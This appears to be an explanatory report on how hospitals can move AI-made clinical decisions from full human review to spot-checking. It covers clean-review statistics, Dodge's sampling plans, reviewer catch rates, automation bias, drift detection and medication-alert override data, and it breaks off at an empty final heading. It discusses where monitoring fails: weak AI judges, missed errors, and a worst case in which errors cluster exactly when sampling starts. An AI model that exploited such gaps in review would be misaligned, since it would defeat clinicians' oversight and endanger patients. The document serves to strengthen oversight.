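# Which hospital decisions could move from full review to spot-checking

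## How hospitals check decisions, and what spot-checking would change

Hospitals rely on a second person to check many routine decisions. A pharmacist reads a doctor's drug order before the drug goes out, and a senior doctor signs the note that a trainee wrote. AI systems now draft, approve, schedule or release some of this work, and a hospital that installs one must decide how much of its output people will still check. Checking all of it takes staff time, often the time the software was meant to save. Spot-checking, in which a qualified person checks only a sample of decisions, takes much less time, but the rest take effect without review. There is little official guidance on how to choose. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, people still closely supervise most clinical AI, and existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as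 the software becomes more autonomous.

### Five decisions in one day

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, requires an authorized practitioner to sign the order and a pharmacist to supervise dispensing, with exceptions such as emergencies in which a delay could harm the patient. Usually a pharmacist also reads the order before the drug leaves the pharmacy, a step called order verification, so the decision is checked before it takes effect.

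The laboratory then measures the patient's potassium. Either a technologist checks the result and releases it, or software releases it under set rules without human review, which is called autoverification. The Joint Commission requires written procedures for critical results, those that signal immediate danger, covering who reports them, to whom and how quickly. The doctor who reads the result after its release provides a further, informal check.

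At a follow-up visit, a resident (a doctor still in training) writes the clinic note and a supervising physician co-signs it. Colleagues may read the note and act on it before the supervisor signs. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) lists late and missing co-signatures among the recurring findings of hospital inspections.

The bill goes through a coder, who turns the medical record into billing codes, and then through claim-checking software. The insurer may audit it months later. The bed assignment gets the least formal checking of the five. A bed manager picks a ward, and the first person to notice a bad match is usually the nurse who receives the patient. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to set goals for bed supply and patient flow and review the results, but this checks totals, not individual assignments.

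So hospitals do not check everything in full today, and much of what they do check, they check late.

### The levels of checking

Under full prospective review, a qualified person checks every decision before it takes effect, as the pharmacist does with the antibiotic. Under full retrospective review, the person checks every decision afterwards, as with most co-signatures. Under spot-checking, the person checks only a sample. A hospital can also review only escalated cases, which the software sends to a person because they fall outside set limits.

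Researchers often use different terms. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) call prospective review "human-in-the-loop". In their "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, the software acts first and staff later review cases that were either flagged or sampled. That term covers two kinds of checking with very different weaknesses. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Escalation works if the software can identify its own hard cases, and they argue that AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

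A hospital that reviews only escalated cases cannot tell how many errors are among the rest. It would also need to review a random sample, which can include cases that the software got wrong with full confidence.

Before adopting any of these arrangements, a hospital can run the software silently. The software processes real patients' data, and the hospital logs the output without showing it to clinicians. Staff then compare the output with what happened. Poursoltan and colleagues consider silent running good evidence of local accuracy but poor evidence of whether the tool helps patients, since nobody has yet acted on its output. They also warn against assuming that every tool should progress from one arrangement to the next, and they expect prospective review to remain the right long-term choice for many uses.

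### What an AI agent adds

Hospitals have for decades used clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations about a particular patient, such as an alert that two drugs interact. The clinician can follow a warning or override it, meaning proceed despite it, but takes the action in both cases.

An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal and acts in other software along the way. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide this into planning, action, reflection (evaluating the results so far) and memory. In their example, an agent asked to optimize a patient's blood-thinning treatment retrieves the guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring program. They would still require a clinician to approve any high-impact step. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online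 book, describes tools that go further. Some fill in sets of orders in advance, some send prior-authorization submissions to insurers without anyone starting the process, and some reply to patients directly in some configurations.

In practice, a recommendation has no effect if a busy person ignores it, whereas an agent's action stands unless somebody stops it.

Overseeing an agent also takes more information. An interview study, *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, concludes that an overseer may need to know which actions the agent has already taken, which it has planned next, and when to step in or shut it down. Checking only the last step can miss an early mistake. For example, an agent might misread a referral and book the wrong scan, then obtain the insurer's approval for that scan and send the patient correct instructions for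 it, so that each later step looks fine by itself.

An AI agent's actions can be checked at different levels. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a paper on kidney care, proposes sorting them into those the agent may carry out automatically, those a clinician must confirm and those the agent must escalate. Watching laboratory values and spotting missing tests would be automatic.

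### Which errors matter most when nobody catches them

Four properties determine how much harm a missed error does. Severity is the harm it causes if nothing stops it, and reversibility is whether staff can undo it. The third is the time available to notice it before the harm is done, and the fourth is whether a later step in ordinary care would catch it anyway. The first two already appear in proposals for governing agents. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, for example, describes assigning authority to an agent according to clinical risk and reversibility. Poursoltan and colleagues address the third by asking whether staff detect errors while correction is still possible.

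Here are rough judgments for one plausible error in each of the five decisions:

| Error | Severity | Reversibility | Time to notice | Later step that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose in an insulin order | Can kill | Partial, with fast treatment | Minutes to hours | Nurse who gives the dose |
| Potassium result under the wrong patient's name | Can be severe | Full, until someone treats on it | Hours | Doctor who sees that it does not fit |
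| Clinic note that omits a drug allergy | None at first, possibly severe later | Easy once seen | Days to years | Next clinician who asks about allergies |
| Wrong billing code | Money, seldom health | Refund or corrected claim | Weeks to months | Insurer's check, or the patient |
| Patient who needs heart monitoring sent to a ward without it | Can be severe | Transfer to another ward | Minutes to hours | Receiving nurse |

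The categories are too broad for a hospital to set one level of checking for each. Orders for stool softeners and insulin are both drug orders, but an error in a stool softener order will rarely hurt anyone. A hospital would have to choose the level of checking for much narrower groups, perhaps single drugs within a dose range.

The last column also calls for caution, because a later step protects the patient only if the person doing it actually checks. A nurse may assume that the pharmacist has already checked the dose. If a hospital also automates the later step with the same model, the second check may miss the same errors as the first.

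### Catch rate, escaped errors and automation bias

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects. An escaped error is a wrong decision that takes effect because no check caught it.

Suppose an AI system prepares 10,000 drug orders a month and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. If pharmacists check every order before dispensing and catch 70% of the errors, they stop 70 wrong orders and miss 30. If they check a random 10% sample instead, it will contain about 10 wrong orders. They will stop about 7 of these, and the other 93 of the month's 100 wrong orders will get through. The hospital does 9,000 fewer checks a month, but 63 more errors get through, or one for every 143 checks saved. Whether that is a good trade depends on the four properties above, and for insulin it would be a terrible one.

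Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 10 of the 100 wrong orders in this sample, so spot-checking is a poor way to catch individual errors. Its value is in helping the hospital estimate how often the software is wrong, so that someone can fix the software or bring back full review.

The software looks safer when the pharmacists check less carefully, because they report only the errors they catch. If 1,000 orders contain 10 errors and the pharmacists catch 70% of them, they find 7 and report an error rate of 0.7% instead of the true 1%. If they catch only 30%, they find 3 and report 0.3%.

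A drop like that is plausible because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, compares clinicians who supervise automated decisions with airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s. Autopilot turned pilots from operators into monitors, and they began to miss warnings, trust the system too much and lose their manual skills. Aviation reduced these problems through redesign and training, which took years of research.

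A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that few edits to an AI draft may mean that the draft was accurate or that the reader barely looked. Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with the AI. In one study the paper cites, AI systems and human staff both extracted hospital quality measures from patient records, and in nearly half of the disagreements the human was wrong and the AI right. Poursoltan and colleagues propose having someone adjudicate the disagreements before counting them as errors by either party.

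### How hospitals reduce supervision of people

Hospitals already have a formal way to loosen supervision of clinicians as evidence accumulates. A hospital grants each clinician privileges, which are permissions to do particular kinds of work, such as sedation or a certain operation. Under Joint Commission standard MS.18.02.01, "a period of focused professional practice evaluation is implemented for all initially requested privileges." The hospital must define its criteria, write a monitoring plan specific to the privilege, and have a method for deciding how long the monitoring lasts. The standard does not set a number of cases or months.

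Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* explains that the rule covers established staff who ask for a new privilege as well as newcomers, and that board certification, experience and reputation do not exempt anyone. The evidence must include work done at the hospital in question, and records from elsewhere can only supplement it.

Periodic evaluation follows under standard MS.18.02.03. Each department chooses the data to collect, the medical staff approve the choice, and the hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke the privilege. Privileges last three years at most. An earlier version of the standard, *MS.08.01.03* (2023), gives procedure outcomes, patterns of blood and drug use, length of stay, illness and deaths as examples of suitable data. It also lists periodic chart review and direct observation as ways to collect them. The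 hospital must define in advance which single incidents or trends trigger closer monitoring.

Focused evaluation begins on the day the hospital grants the privilege, so the clinician is already treating patients, and colleagues commonly review the charts afterwards. Full prospective review happens earlier, during training. The standards mostly govern a move from closer to lighter monitoring.

Hospitals also carry out these evaluations badly. Of the ten medical-staff requirements that inspectors cited most in 2025, according to the Vargas list, three concerned periodic evaluation and two concerned focused evaluation. Some hospitals had no record of any focused evaluation for new clinicians. Others judged anesthesiologists, psychiatrists and radiologists on the same generic figures, such as length of stay and readmissions, which reveal little about how well a radiologist reads scans. A spot-checking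 program for AI could deteriorate in the same way, with staff completing the forms but measuring the wrong thing.

Some researchers want to extend the clinical model to software. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes a 2025 proposal by the physician Eric Bressman and co-authors to license generative AI. A system would have to pass tests, serve a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system and receive a defined scope of practice. Each hospital would grant it local privileges and could revoke them, and the system would take updated tests every year.

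### Where the comparison with software fails

Clinicians make their mistakes separately. If one doctor habitually gives too much fluid to patients with kidney failure, only that doctor's patients suffer. A model with the same fault repeats it for every such patient, on every ward and in every hospital that uses it, until someone notices.

Reviewers can gather evidence about software much faster than about staff, at least for common errors, because every review of a model's decisions bears on the same model. Three hundred reviews spread over 200 doctors would amount to only one or two per doctor, which reveals almost nothing about any of them. Rare errors are harder to detect. If a fault makes the model wrong about 10 patients among 10,000, a 5% sample will more often than not include none of them.

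Evidence about software can also become outdated suddenly. A surgeon's skill changes slowly, and the three-year cycle for renewing privileges relies on that. But a vendor can replace a model overnight, and the old version's clean record may then be little evidence of how well the new one works. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the lawyer James Hennessy warns that an agent approved in January might operate quite differently by July. The article adds that users can learn a fixed system's blind spots and work around them, but an agent that keeps changing may develop new ones they do not know about. A hospital's patients also change, so even an unaltered model can become less accurate.

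Ordinary incident reports may not catch errors that spot-checking misses. AHRQ cautions that AI can produce output that looks plausible but is clinically wrong, and that existing safety systems may not capture such failures unless they are adjusted.

A hospital that spot-checks AI needs a return rule, set in advance, that restores full review when errors or changes appear. The closest precedent in the standards for clinicians is that each new privilege starts a period of focused evaluation, however good the clinician's record. A hospital could treat each model update the same way, provided the vendor tells it about the update.

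## How many clean reviews justify checking fewer decisions

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends that people review every output of a clinical AI system until there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably. The amount of evidence needed depends on the error rate a hospital can accept. The calculation is simplest when reviewers check n decisions and find no errors.

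### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong, and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each review then has a 1 − p chance of being clean, and n reviews in a row have a (1 − p)^n chance. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the record:

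(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 reviews, this is very close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No patient in these series was reported to have died or lost a limb because of a blood-vessel injury, but depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

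In Utah's program for AI prescription renewals, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. If all 250 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2%. With 1,000 clean reviews, it falls to 0.3%. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 clean reviews, which would take 15 months at a service that makes 2,000 decisions a month and reviews them all.

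The upper limit is a worst case, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives the example of a hospital with two feeding-tube complications in about 500 insertions, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital adds a radiologist's check and then sees no complications in 125 insertions. By the rule of three, the risk could still be 2.4%, six times the old rate. The paper's preferred best estimate, 2/(5n), gives 0.32%. That may be the better figure for comparing two procedures, but a hospital about to remove a safeguard needs to know how high the risk could be.

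Clean reviews also do little to distinguish between two low error rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean run of 520 tests is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely changes the odds between them.

Reviewers usually find a few errors, so the hospital needs a limit that allows for them. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on a diagnostic agent in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They scored each case by how well the collected evidence supported a diagnosis. The top half could skip clinician review only if the 95% lower limit on accuracy in that half was at least 95%. Otherwise, they tried accepting diagnoses on which five repeated runs agreed. If that failed too, clinicians reviewed everything.

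On 551 acute-care cases, 98.9% of the diagnoses in the top half were correct. But when the required accuracy was raised to 98%, clinicians had to review everything in 85.5% of the simulated deployments. Each simulation used 300 cases to set the rule, so only about 150 fell in the top half, where a single error brings the lower limit on accuracy down to about 97%. The agent was probably accurate enough, but 300 cases were too few to show it.

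### Reviewers who miss errors

A clean review means only that the reviewer found nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If reviewers catch a fraction s of errors, n clean reviews limit only p × s, so the limit on the true error rate p is about 3/(ns). With a catch rate of 35%, roughly what researchers have measured among doctors checking AI-drafted patient messages, 250 clean reviews support a limit of only 3.4%, compared with 1.2% if reviewers caught every error. Lowering the limit to 1.2% would take about 714 clean reviews.

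Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

AI "judges", models that grade another model's output, could make 30,000 reviews easy, but they can have a very low catch rate for the errors that matter. In one pediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges asked for a pass-or-fail grade passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. At a catch rate of 5%, 30,000 clean machine reviews are no stronger evidence than 1,500 clean reviews by a perfect reviewer.

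The formula also assumes that the hospital fixes n in advance. If staff keep reviewing until they get 250 clean decisions in a row, even a bad model will eventually qualify. A model with a 2% error rate has only a 0.6% chance of getting any given 250 decisions all right, but it will reach 250 in a row after about 7,800 reviews on average.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves a related problem for developers who want to stop testing once the chance of a new kind of failure is low enough. It gives an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. A hospital that checks its counts every week needs either a limit with this property or a number of reviews chosen in advance.

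### What a sample can find

If a service makes 2,000 decisions a month and 0.1% of them contain a harmful error, it makes two harmful errors a month. A 5% random sample covers 100 of the month's decisions and has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of including at least one harmful error. If reviewers catch 35% of the harmful errors they read, the chance that they notice one is about 3%. Over a year, the service would make about 24 harmful errors, and there is a 30% chance that the samples would include none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of a month's two errors, even perfect reviewers would have to read about 78% of the decisions.

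A hospital can improve its spot-checks by choosing which decisions to review. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 decisions are orders for high-risk drugs such as insulin, blood thinners and opioids, and these orders contain 80% of the harmful errors. If reviewers spend 70 of their 100 reviews on these orders and 30 on the rest, the chance of including at least one harmful error rises from 10% to about 43%. For the same reason, it also makes sense to review more decisions about patients for whom a normal dose can be dangerous, such as those with kidney failure, and more unusual cases, where there is little evidence about the software.

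A weighted sample overstates the error rate unless the hospital corrects for the weighting. If reviewers find two errors among the 70 high-risk orders and none among the other 30, the raw rate is 2%. But each high-risk review represents about 2.9 orders, so the two errors represent about 5.7 of the month's 2,000 orders, or 0.29%. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI decisions, records each event's probability of selection so that this kind of correction is possible.

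Part of the sample should still be purely random. The hospital sets the weights from what it already believes about risk, so a heavily weighted sample may miss faults in a group nobody considered risky. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and analyzing them separately from the high-risk ones. If cases go to a person when two checks disagree, they would also review some cases where the checks agreed, because both may have made the same error. They would also hide the AI's verdict from the auditor. In a mammography study they cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

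### Dodge's plan for switching between full review and sampling

Factories faced this problem long before hospitals did. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting goods as they came off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out in two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are clean.
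2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

The return rule is built in, so nobody has to debate whether an error was bad enough to bring back full inspection.

To see how much inspection this takes, let p again be the error rate. Dodge showed that full inspection lasts on average u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items. Sampling lasts on average v = 1/(fp) items, because inspectors look at a fraction f of them and find a fraction p of those defective. Over a full cycle they inspect all of the u items and a fraction f of the v items, so the average fraction inspected is

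F = (u + fv) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

If inspectors correct every error they see, the escaped-error rate is p(1 − F). With i = 250 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| True error rate | Average run of full review | Average run of sampling | Share reviewed, F | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 284 decisions | 10,000 decisions | 12.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 500 decisions | 2,000 decisions | 28% | 0.36% |
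| 2% | 7,800 decisions | 500 decisions | 94.5% | 0.11% |

Fewer errors escape when the true error rate is 2% than when it is 0.5%, because the worse system spends nearly all its time under full review. The escaped-error rate peaks at about 0.44%, when the true error rate is about 0.85%. A hospital can therefore choose i and f to cap the escaped-error rate without knowing how good the software is. But 0.44% is 44 in every 10,000 decisions, which would be far too many for insulin overdoses. Lowering the cap to 0.1% with the same 10% sample would require an i of about 1,100.

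Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection after one defect the plan's weakest point, because it makes the inspection workload change so often. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed to keep sampling after a defect and return to full inspection only if another turned up within a set number of items. Another of their versions adds a check of the next four items after any defect. In one version from *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959), inspectors who find a defective item check the whole batch it came from.

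A hospital could combine these ideas based on how severe the error is. After one error that could have killed a patient, the hospital would restore full review at once, and staff would check similar recent decisions. For wrong billing codes, it could wait for a second error before restoring full review.

### How software breaks the plan's assumptions

Dodge assumed that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that inspectors catch every error, but none of these assumptions is safe for AI in a hospital.

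A model's errors cluster in particular groups of patients. If it mishandles kidney failure, it will do so for nearly every patient who has it, so 250 clean reviews that include only four of these patients test for that fault only four times. The hospital needs a separate count for each group in which the software might behave differently. Running the model several times may not expose the fault either. When Qiu and colleagues removed imaging findings from the records of patients with liver cancer, the agent misdiagnosed several of them in all five runs.

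Imperfect reviewers weaken the plan in two ways, because they let errors through and the errors they miss can't trigger a return to full review. Suppose 2% of decisions contain an error and reviewers catch 35% of the errors in the decisions they check. They then report errors in only 0.7% of those decisions. Compared with reviewers who catch every error, they check 39% of decisions instead of 94.5%, and the share of all decisions with an uncaught error rises from 0.11% to 1.7%.

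The error rate can also change even if the software stays the same. In the liver-cancer test, with complete records, 98.9% of the diagnoses in the agent's top half were correct. Adding more patients with a less common type of tumor lowered the figure to 88.3%.

Lieberman proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) that the plan still caps escaped errors even if the error rate is not constant. The cap is then (1/f − 1)/(i + 1/f), or 3.5% for i = 250 and f = 0.1, about eight times the earlier cap. This worst case occurs when every decision is right during full review and wrong during sampling. Hryniewicz reports a comparison of this case to an evil demon trying to outsmart the inspector. Ordinary software will not repeat this pattern cycle after cycle, but a bad update just after full review ends could produce it once.

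A milder change still lets many errors through. With a 10% sample and perfect reviewers, nine errors escape on average before reviewers find the first. If an update raises the error rate to 2%, reviewers find the first error after about 500 decisions, or a week at 2,000 decisions a month. If reviewers catch only 35% of the errors in the decisions they check, about 28 errors escape over three weeks before they find one.

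### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a decision is worth its cost when

error rate × catch rate × cost of the harm > cost of a review.

In the earlier example of AI-prepared drug orders, pharmacists stopped one error for every 143 checks. If a check costs $2, stopping an error costs $286, so the checks are worth their cost if the average error would cause more than $286 of harm.

A hospital can combine this condition with the rule of three. After n clean reviews, the error rate times the catch rate is at most about 3/n, so full review is probably no longer worth its cost once n exceeds three times the cost of the harm divided by the cost of a review. If a review costs $2, the hospital needs 150 clean reviews when an error costs $100, and 15,000 when an error costs $10,000. The hospital doesn't need to know the catch rate, because careless reviewing makes the clean record less informative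 and the reviews less valuable in the same proportion. But this calculation shows only whether the present reviews are worth the money. The software may still be dangerous, and the hospital may do better to improve the reviews than to drop them.

The condition implies checking either every decision in a group or none, since each check has the same expected value. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a similar all-or-nothing criterion for factories. Papadakis, who reviewed how it worked in practice, points out that it depends on monitoring the process continuously with control charts and on keeping items from a process that has gone wrong from reaching the inspector. A hospital has no such assurance about AI. It needs to check a sample even where full review is not worthwhile, so that it can detect changes in the error rate. In several of the factory examples, managers hoped to stop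 full inspection but had to continue it indefinitely.

Some people will object to putting any price on a death. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, holds that a small expected cost never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. A hospital that agrees could set a maximum rate of fatal errors and apply the break-even condition only to software that stays below it.

### Updates, drift and the return to full review

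The count of clean reviews should restart at zero by default after an AI tool is updated. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about AI judges, treat a vendor's change to the underlying model as a new version even when the product keeps its name. *High Time for Pathology AI* also covers changes to scanners, tissue staining and workflow. After any such change, it calls for an impact assessment and, where warranted, a new validation before the tool goes back into use, along with a plan for restoring the old version.

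Restarting the count after every small patch could mean that full review never ends. If a vendor updates monthly and a drug group has only 200 orders a month, the count will never reach 250. One compromise is to run the new version on cases that people have already reviewed. Where its output is identical, the old review still applies, so staff need to read only the outputs that changed. This works less well for agents, whose actions depend on live systems. It is also less reliable if the vendor tunes the software on those same cases, so the hospital should keep some of them secret from the vendor.

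To detect slower changes, hospitals can use a control chart, which graphs a measure over time with limits that show how much it varies by chance. Suppose reviewers check 400 decisions a month and normally disagree with 16 of them. With limits set at three standard deviations, a common choice, the hospital would investigate any month with 28 or more disagreements. It would also investigate any month with four or fewer, which could be a sign of automation bias.

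A chart like this is slow to reveal a small, lasting rise. If disagreements increase to 22 a month, each month's count has only about an 11% chance of crossing the upper limit. A cumulative-sum chart detects such a rise sooner. Staff subtract, say, 18 from each month's count and keep a running total, resetting it to zero whenever it goes negative. If the alarm is set at 15, a steady 22 disagreements a month triggers it in the fourth month.

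The problems a chart can reveal depend on what the hospital plots. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe monitoring 17 imaging algorithms at Mayo Clinic that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Charts and weekly emails showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, a change to the description of a type of scan had kept images from reaching the algorithm. But the charts tracked use, and the team still relied on people to notice wrong output. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, a paper on AI in radiotherapy, suggests tracking each user separately, which could make automation bias easier to see.

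Hospitals often cannot count on the vendor to monitor an AI tool after deployment. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan to do so. A tool's performance may change little over time, though. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses, but warns that hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing practices may see more.

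A workable rule would restore full review after a severe error, a control-chart alarm or a model update the hospital has not yet tested. The hospital should set the thresholds before it sees the results. When Qiu and colleagues instead searched their calibration cases for the threshold that let the most diagnoses skip review, the agent met its accuracy target much less often on new cases.

### Tasks with many steps

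An AI agent that is accurate at each step can still make errors in many tasks. If a task takes ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time when the earlier steps were right, it completes about 90% of tasks (0.99^10) without an error. To complete 99% of these tasks without an error, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step.

If the errors mostly fall on the same difficult patients, more than 90% of tasks will have no errors. R-BED recommends adding the separate error rates when their overlap is unknown, which here gives an error in up to 10% of tasks. A later step may correct an earlier mistake, but Qiu and colleagues note that omissions in an agent's early questions to a patient can grow into larger errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a correct final answer can also follow unsafe steps.

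This affects what the hospital should sample. Suppose reviewers check each of the ten steps 250 times, each time on a different task, and find no errors. The limit for each step is 1.2%, and adding the ten limits gives 12% for the whole task. If they instead check all ten steps of the same 250 tasks, they still do 2,500 checks, but finding no errors gives a limit of 1.2% for the whole task.

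## Warnings on medication orders and why clinicians override them

How much a clean record is worth depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Medication warnings provide the longest-running evidence of how clinicians behave when software makes them respond to every item it flags. Studies usually find that clinicians override most warnings, but the override rate alone is little evidence of whether they are paying attention or whether patients are safe.

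### How software produces a warning

A hospital typically buys the rules for these warnings from a company that maintains a drug database, and may then adjust them. When a prescriber signs an order, the software compares it with the patient's record. An interaction warning appears if the new drug could react badly with one the patient already takes. An allergy warning appears if the drug matches or resembles one on the patient's allergy list. A duplicate warning appears if the patient already has an order for the same or a similar drug, and an age warning appears if the drug is risky for older people.

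Dose and kidney-function warnings depend on numerical limits. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, dose warnings appeared when an order was at least 5% above the maximum daily dose in the drug database (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*). Kidney warnings use an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear waste from the blood. One limit for the diabetes drug metformin is 50 mL per minute.

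Passive warnings appear on the screen without requiring a response. Interruptive warnings require the prescriber to change the order, cancel it or override the warning before continuing. The software may offer a menu of reasons for the override. Prescribers at the Brigham gave a reason for only 23% of the dose warnings they overrode, and over half of those reasons were "Will monitor".

Many false alarms start with the patient's record. The medication list may be out of date, or the allergy list may include a drug the patient has since taken safely.

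### Override rates and appropriate overrides

Researchers judge whether overrides were appropriate by writing criteria for each type of warning, which pharmacists or doctors then apply to patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

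Two of the studies show how much results vary by type of warning. Nanji and colleagues studied outpatient practices from 2009 to 2011, and the other study covered intensive care units in 2016 and 2017.

| Type of warning | Outpatients: overridden | Outpatients: overrides judged appropriate | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
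| Interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | – | – |
| Dose | – | – | 97% | 44% |
| Age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the overrides of kidney warnings. In intensive care, reviewers judged most kidney overrides appropriate, probably in part because staff there watch patients continuously and can react quickly if a drug builds up.

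The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but different teams reached very different verdicts. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, judged 68% of interaction overrides in primary care appropriate, while Nanji and colleagues judged 12% appropriate among outpatients in the same three years. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, which should have made appropriate overrides rarer.

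The override rate depends on how researchers define an override. In the Korean study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many doctors who accepted a warning later prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, whereas their earlier work had counted only the first response.

Most of these figures describe software from before 2018, but newer evidence also shows a high override rate. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to generalize about whether prescribers are right to override.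 Only five of the 44 studies in the review assessed what happened to patients.

### What a 90% override rate can mean

Suppose three different warnings each appear 1,000 times, and prescribers override each of them 900 times and change the order 100 times.

| | Warning A | Warning B | Warning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders among the 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong orders changed | 0 | 100 | 50 |
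| Wrong orders overridden | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Catch rate | No errors to catch | 100% | 25% |

Warning A is useless because it interrupts prescribers 1,000 times and leads them to change 100 orders that were fine. If one in ten of the wrong orders that prescribers change after seeing Warning B would have injured a patient, that warning prevents ten injuries, which makes it valuable. At 15 seconds each, its 1,000 interruptions take about four hours of prescribers' time, or 25 minutes for each injury prevented.

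Warning C is the worrying one because prescribers let through three-quarters of the wrong orders, even though reviewers would judge 83% of its overrides appropriate, a figure typical of the published studies.

A hospital that reviews only overrides can't tell A from B, because in both cases every override was appropriate. It also needs to review a sample of the orders that prescribers changed. Even then, it won't know how many of those orders prescribers would have corrected without a warning. To find out, it could record the warning without showing it for a randomly chosen half of the orders and compare the two halves.

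Wong and colleagues counted 1,525 high-dose warnings in the Brigham's intensive care units. Prescribers overrode 1,418 of them, and reviewers judged 159 of those overrides inappropriate. Prescribers therefore caught at most 40% of the errors (107 of 266), assuming that all 107 of the other warnings led them to correct a real error.

The upper limit on the share of errors that prescribers catch appears to be lower for kidney warnings. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 warnings and that only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. If the sample was representative, prescribers caught at most about 28% of the errors.

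### Harm after overrides in intensive care

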